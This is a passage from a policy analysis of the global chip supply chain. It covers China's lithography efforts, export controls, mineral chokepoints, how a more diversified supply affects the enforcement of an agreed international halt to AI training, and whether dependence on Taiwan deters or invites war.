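China has started to produce immersion DUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a move towards limited commercial use. The state-owned manufacturer plans to make five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year and plans to make 30 per cent more in 2027. The Chinese machines are slower, still contain some critical parts from Japan, and may need many months of testing before a fab can depend on them. In a June analysis cited by bin.ua, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected Chinese immersion machines to enter commercial use only in the mid-2030s. That now looks too late for the first machines, though it could be about right for large numbers of them.

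An EUV machine is much harder to build. In early 2025 a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype, partly by taking apart older ASML equipment. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* relays a Reuters report that the prototype could produce EUV light but had not made any working chips. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The mirrors are among the hardest parts to make, and Chinese institutes remain behind ASML's supplier, Zeiss.

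The light source needs work too. In autumn 2026, Landau Flint showed a prototype EUV source in Shanghai, and its staff said production was three to five years away (2029 to 2031) (*Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026)). The company lists one of its smaller models at just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds of watts. If a 500-watt source let a machine print 175 wafers an hour, a 15-watt source would allow only about five.

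These dates are for the first chips or the first light sources, and profitable mass production usually comes later. China has the advantage of knowing that the design works, but even if it needed only half the 12 years ASML took, it would not reach mass production until 2031.

Huawei is trying to improve its chips without waiting for China to build its own EUV machines. Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, confirmed in October that China was developing the machines but gave no date. The company is shortening the paths that signals take through its chips, and hopes that by 2031 its designs will match the transistor density of a 1.4nm process (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026)). SMIC would still have to print each fine layer several times, so the chips could be very good but not cheap.

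### Did the export controls slow China down?

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, and from 2022 extended its controls to DUV equipment. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which a House committee approved in April. It would stop ASML from dealing with SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other Chinese chipmakers, even to repair immersion machines they already own.

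The ban on repairs could matter more than the ban on sales. If SMIC made half a million wafers a month and each needed 40 immersion exposures, it would need 20 million exposures a month. A machine that prints 250 wafers an hour and runs 80 per cent of the time can do about 144,000 exposures a month, so SMIC would need about 140 machines. China has probably bought at least that many from ASML, but its own manufacturer will have made only about 25 by the end of 2027.

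Supporters of the controls can point to the shortage of lithography machines, the poor yields and the lack of Chinese-made memory. Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers, which had struggled to win their business. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) notes that Chinese companies now sell more etching and deposition equipment than the American firm KLA. KLA mostly sells inspection machines, so this is a weak comparison, but the Chinese companies have clearly grown. The EUV prototype also arrived long before ASML's chief executive expected.

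The timing only partly supports the critics' case. Jacobs describes the EUV project as part of a six-year national programme, which suggests that it began soon after the 2018 restrictions. But China had set up a national fund to build its chip industry in 2014, so it already wanted to be self-reliant before those restrictions. The controls have probably reduced the number of advanced chips China can make now, but also increased the money and urgency behind its efforts to eventually replace foreign machines. They look more successful to people who think the most important years for AI will come before about 2030 than to people who expect them in the following decade.

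### Minerals that are common in the ground

China has a much stronger position in minerals, and Akimitsu asked whether geology explains it. The table compares how concentrated reserves, mining and refining are for four minerals, using the same index as for chips.

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% |
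| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% |

The index rises at every stage. China has only 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the metal. Brazil has about a quarter of the reserves of both graphite and rare earths and produces almost none of either. Akimitsu concludes that people created these chokepoints and that industrial policy can therefore remove them. The figures rule out geology as the main reason for China's lead in refining, but they don't show how much of that lead came from government policy rather than cheap power or an early start.

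Companies are unlikely to build the missing refineries on their own. A new refinery needs a reliable supply of ore and committed buyers, and an established Chinese rival can cut its prices until the newcomer fails. A government could remove much of that risk by guaranteeing a price or promising to buy the output. It would have to be patient, because a mine takes four to five years to build even at a known deposit. It would also have to choose projects carefully, because making graphite from petroleum coke instead of mining it would increase dependence on China, which produces over 90 per cent of battery-grade synthetic graphite.

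Policy also helped concentrate chipmaking in Taiwan, whose government provided nearly half of TSMC's original capital in 1987. But a fab is much harder to copy than a refinery, because a newcomer such as Rapidus has to master a process that only a few companies have made work.

### How fast each step is spreading

Governments could probably diversify mineral refining faster than advanced chipmaking, but the supply of several minerals has become more concentrated. Between 2020 and 2025, the concentration index rose from 9,401 to 9,804 for gallium production and from 3,768 to 5,054 for rare-earth mining.

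Advanced chip production is slowly spreading across countries. TrendForce's 2024 country shares give a concentration index of about 4,660, equivalent to production split equally among 2.1 countries. Its forecast for 2030 gives an index between 3,800 and 4,100, equivalent to about 2.5 countries. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, 45 per cent of the world's advanced capacity would remain in 2030, compared with 34 per cent in 2024.

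Production is spreading much less between companies. TSMC still makes over 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips, according to UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*, and plans to expand its capacity for 2nm and A16 by 70 per cent a year from 2026 to 2028. That would be a 2.9-fold increase in two years. If its rivals began with 10 per cent of this market, they would have to expand 6.5-fold in the same period to reach 20 per cent.

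Packaging should start to spread to the United States towards the end of the decade, and sooner if Intel wins large orders. CXMT could become the fourth major supplier of high-bandwidth memory if its early batches lead to volume production, though it would mainly serve Chinese customers. EUV lithography is likely to remain concentrated the longest. Even if China meets its own target, only ASML's EUV machines will be able to make working chips before 2028.

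## Whether a safer supply weakens control

Either an earthquake or a deliberate government decision can close a chokepoint in the chip supply. Anything that protects buyers from the earthquake might also help them get around a government cutoff, including buyers the government has good reason to stop.

Suppose three plants can make the same chip. Buyers still get some chips if any one plant keeps working, but a halt to production succeeds only if all three stop. If each plant has a 2 per cent chance of a long shutdown in any year, from unrelated causes, the chance that all three shut down in the same year is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If each plant's government independently has a 90 per cent chance of honouring a halt, the chance that all three honour it is 0.9³, or 73 per cent.

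Plants that don't share hazards survive disasters better, but a halt becomes harder only if separate companies or governments control them. TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Tainan are far apart, but the same company runs both, and the US government can already give orders about the chips from either.

### Control belongs to whoever holds the node

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments use other countries' reliance on a shared network to coerce them. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because large hubs are efficient and newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). A registry of chip sales would use the panopticon effect, and an export ban would use the chokepoint effect.

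A state also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. The United States and its allies could get information from SWIFT, the messaging service banks use for international payments, and could also exclude banks from it. On the internet, the United States could collect a great deal of data from American companies but had no institution that could make them cut other states off. The EU had influence over SWIFT but rarely used that influence, because its financial regulation was split between member states.

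Edward Fishman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, and that leading the market isn't enough. Simple arithmetic supports this. If companies under American authority make 90 per cent of a product, a country they refuse to supply can compete for at most 10 per cent of the world's output. If their share falls to 60 per cent, that country can compete for at most 40 per cent, even though the companies still dominate the market.

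Using a chokepoint also encourages others to find a way around it. Farrell and Newman noted that China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. They thought the United States had more to fear from its allies, who control some of the hubs and could build alternatives to others. In chipmaking, those allies include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. American control over AI chips therefore depends partly on whether these countries continue to approve of how Washington uses it.

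### China's hold on minerals

China has used the same method with minerals. It began restricting gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025 and widened the rules that October. According to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025), the 2024 ban caused shortages in the United States, and some companies imported the metals through third countries, much as smugglers bring Nvidia chips into China.

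After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in late October 2025, China suspended its gallium, germanium and antimony ban and the wider rare-earth rules for a year. It has since extended both suspensions by about two months. The rare-earth suspension now ends on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the suspension of the ban ends on 27 January. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that exporters still need licences and that China still forbids sales to the American military.

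The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. It also reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule against renting restricted chips abroad. The United States can deny China advanced chips, but it has to consider what China might withhold in return.

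A safer supply of minerals would therefore strengthen American control over chips. If American companies had two years' stock of gallium, a threat to cut it off would put much less pressure on Washington to relax its chip rules. They could build up that stock during a pause in China's export ban, but only if Beijing approved the licences, and the applications would help Beijing see who was stockpiling. New refineries would take longer. When the suspension began, Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) predicted that no Western project would reach a useful scale within 12 months.

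### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the main ways of protecting supply. In it, an export ban is one government's refusal to sell to another country, and an agreed halt is a joint decision by the main AI powers to stop training more powerful models.

| Remedy | Earthquake | War over Taiwan | Export ban | Agreed halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks of finished AI chips | Cover the gap | Help for months | Help until the stock is out of date | Weaken it if nobody counts them |
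| Stocks of materials | Help if suppliers are hit | Little help if fabs stop | Help a lot with cheap minerals | Hardly affect it |
| More plants run by the same firms in cooperating countries | Help a lot | Help once packaging moves too | Help mainly the host country | Add some sites to inspect |
| More independent firms in those countries | Help a lot | Help most, but slowly | Give buyers other sellers to try | Add companies and governments that must comply |
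| Chipmaking in states outside the agreement, or in many small fabs | Helps | Helps | Can defeat it | Could make it unenforceable |

A stock of AI chips large enough to be useful in a war could also train a forbidden model. Even one week's purchases in 2026 are equivalent to about 650,000 H100s, roughly as many as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Barnett warns that governments expecting a halt might stockpile chips beforehand so that they could hide some.

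Governments could reduce this danger by registering the chips and letting inspectors count them. The inspectors would have to visit the warehouse, since remote location checks don't work on chips that are switched off. Stocks of materials such as gallium are much less of a worry, because turning them into chips would still require a fab.

Building more plants for the same companies adds little inspection work. If each new fab needed 100 inspectors paid $200,000 a year, the inspectors would cost $20 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the price of a $25 billion fab. The main weakness of this approach is that each plant is subject to the law of the country it is in. A fab in Arizona would help Europe after an earthquake in Taiwan, but it wouldn't protect Europe from an American export ban.

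Independent companies would give better protection against a failure of TSMC itself, if chip designers had already prepared versions of their chips for another foundry's process. They would also weaken control more. TSMC has more orders than it can fill, so it loses little by turning away a suspicious customer, whereas a new foundry with empty production lines would have a strong reason to accept one. The governments of the United States, South Korea and Japan would also have to apply the same rules, or buyers would go to the country with the most lenient ones.

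A country outside the agreement could defeat a halt altogether by making its own chips, and China already has advanced fabs. But a halt without China would probably fail anyway, and Barnett's plan assumes an agreement between China and the United States. If China joined, inspectors could count the output of its few large fabs much as they would TSMC's.

Many small fabs would be harder to watch than a few large ones. But at the electron-beam speeds that Fab2's plan implies, writing the 20,000 processors for a secret cluster would take 250 machines a year, and the owner would still have to buy high-bandwidth memory. Small fabs would become a serious problem for regulators only if they became much faster and their owners could get memory without anyone noticing.

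### Keeping the chain narrow or building outside Taiwan

Barnett wants to keep chipmaking concentrated in countries likely to accept inspections, but governments and many AI companies want more capacity outside Taiwan. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants 40 per cent of leading-edge manufacturing in the United States before the administration leaves office, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan pushes back on US calls to relocate semiconductor capacity* (2026). The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) reports that the EU also wants Taiwanese investment. Anthropic lists its dependence on Taiwan as a business risk, and Musk's companies are building Terafab.

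The two recommendations are largely compatible if the new plants go to countries that would accept inspections. Most of the fabs planned outside Taiwan are in the United States, Japan and Europe, which might accept them. But a country that cooperates on chip supply won't necessarily cooperate on a halt. China would want proof that the United States was complying, which could mean letting foreign inspectors into American fabs and data centres. Barnett concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept this today, but notes that Washington and Moscow allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep mistrust.

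It also matters which steps stay concentrated, because supply needs every step to work, while a halt can rely on just one concentrated step. If there were ten advanced foundries instead of three, inspectors could still find most of them by tracking ASML's EUV machines. ASML's monopoly is less dangerous to supply than TSMC's dominance, because a fab can keep using its existing machines for years if it can get spare parts and repairs. Spreading out the fabs while toolmaking stays concentrated would therefore make supply much safer and still let inspectors find most fabs. It wouldn't provide a quick way to stop production, since fabs don't need new machines every month.

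Barnett's advice conflicts more with the amount of new capacity than with its location. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, told Washington that moving 40 per cent of the island's chip capacity to the United States would be "impossible", and said that Taiwan would keep expanding at home and abroad. Most new American fabs will therefore add to the world's chip supply instead of replacing Taiwanese production, so there would be more chips to find if a halt came later.

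In the forum post *Longtermist X-Risk Cases for working in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Alex Ray suggests that people who want to reduce existential risks (x-risks), which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, consider working to diversify chipmaking. Ray thinks they could do so without adding much to the world's chipmaking capacity. Ray's concern is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of this research already needs a lot of computing power, and studying the inner workings of models may need much more. A war over Taiwan could leave the researchers without chips while AI remained dangerous. Ray admits that the suggestion is controversial, because many people who worry about existential risk don't want to speed up chipmaking.

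Diversifying without adding capacity would be expensive. A $25 billion fab kept idle for emergencies would cost $5 billion a year over five years, and no company would pay for that without public money. Ray's plan also wouldn't reserve the chips for alignment researchers, and in a war, armies and the largest AI companies would probably outbid them. A government could help the researchers more cheaply by setting aside some existing chips. One per cent of the computing power that customers will have by the end of 2026 equals about 550,000 H100s. Ray's argument is stronger for a war lasting many years, because the existing chips would wear out.

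### Does dependence on Taiwan deter war or invite it?

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield". According to this theory, China won't attack because it needs Taiwanese chips, and other countries will defend Taiwan because they need them too. Asia Times reports that China gets about a third of its chips from the island. It also describes the opposite theory, that the fabs give China one more reason to take Taiwan.

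In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that Taiwan's fabs deter an invasion because they would be useless to the invader. An invader can pump oil from a captured well, but a captured TSMC fab would still need Dutch machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals. ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the EUV machines remotely. Their research on trade and conflict found that countries are less likely to fight when they trade goods that depend on inputs nobody can seize. This general pattern supports their argument but is only indirect evidence about Taiwan, where China's claim to the island matters far more than trade.

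In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) looked for a way to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan without threatening a war between great powers. They proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machines if China invaded (McKinney, 2024, *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*).

Both arguments assume that China would want working fabs. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) think China might be content to stop them from supplying the United States. American export controls have cut China off from most of Taiwan's best AI chips, so a halt in production would hurt American AI companies badly and China less. If so, destroying the machines would achieve China's aim. In the policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect an invasion to do much more harm to Western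 AI than to China's, and recommend making AI chips at home.

Players have launched such attacks in Intelligence Rising, a simulation game in which they take the roles of governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in about a third of recent games, China's military seized TSMC's fabs, with computing power the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan. This shows that people thinking about an AI race readily come up with the idea of seizing the fabs. It is weak evidence of what China's leaders would do, since they have many other things to consider, including the damage to their own economy.

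An attack would also do less for China's position in AI than the theory implies. If China still has about 9 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026, it will have the equivalent of 5 million H100s, and everyone else will have 50 million. If everyone else then got no new chips, Huawei made 7.5 million H100-equivalents a year, and 9 per cent of all chips failed each year, China would still need almost five years to catch up. That output would be ten times Huawei's 2026 target even if each of its chips matched an H100. An attack could therefore stop the American lead from growing but wouldn't soon reverse it. China's leaders would be most tempted to attack if they believed that the next few years of growth would decide the contest.

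Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) doubts that chips would do much to provoke or deter a Chinese invasion. It calls the captured fabs a "hollow prize" and considers the silicon shield weak. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, similarly said that chips would neither cause China to invade nor stop it, in remarks quoted in Domino Theory's *Is the silicon shield real*. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also expect politics to remain the most important factor in China's decision.

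People who do think chips matter disagree about whether building fabs outside Taiwan makes war more likely. Pham and Scholten fear that a United States with its own complete supply chain would be less willing to defend Taiwan, though they approve of TSMC's Arizona fabs because the rest of the chain remains spread across allied countries. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears instead that TSMC's investment will give the United States a larger stake in Taiwan and draw it into a war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think that an attack will be less useful to China once the new fabs are ready, and that this gives China a reason to act sooner.

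Taiwan's government is trying to stay indispensable. After TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States in July, the government said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, François Wu, says in TRT World's *Taiwan plans to keep 'most advanced' chip production on home soil* that the best way to protect the industry is to "prevent the war", not to move the fabs.

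Wu has an obvious interest in saying so, but even a small change in the risk of war could matter more than where the next few fabs go. Suppose a war would stop all of Taiwan's fabs and has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. Reducing Taiwan's share of advanced capacity from 66 to 55 per cent would cut the expected loss by a sixth. If the move also raised the chance of war to 2.4 per cent, the benefit would disappear (0.02 × 66 = 0.024 × 55). Nobody can estimate that precisely how a fab in Arizona would affect the risk of war, or even say whether the fab would raise or lower that risk.

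A war would be as bad for control of AI as for the supply of chips. Barnett expects that fighting between the United States and China would rule out even basic diplomacy on AI and increase the pressure on both countries to build more powerful systems.
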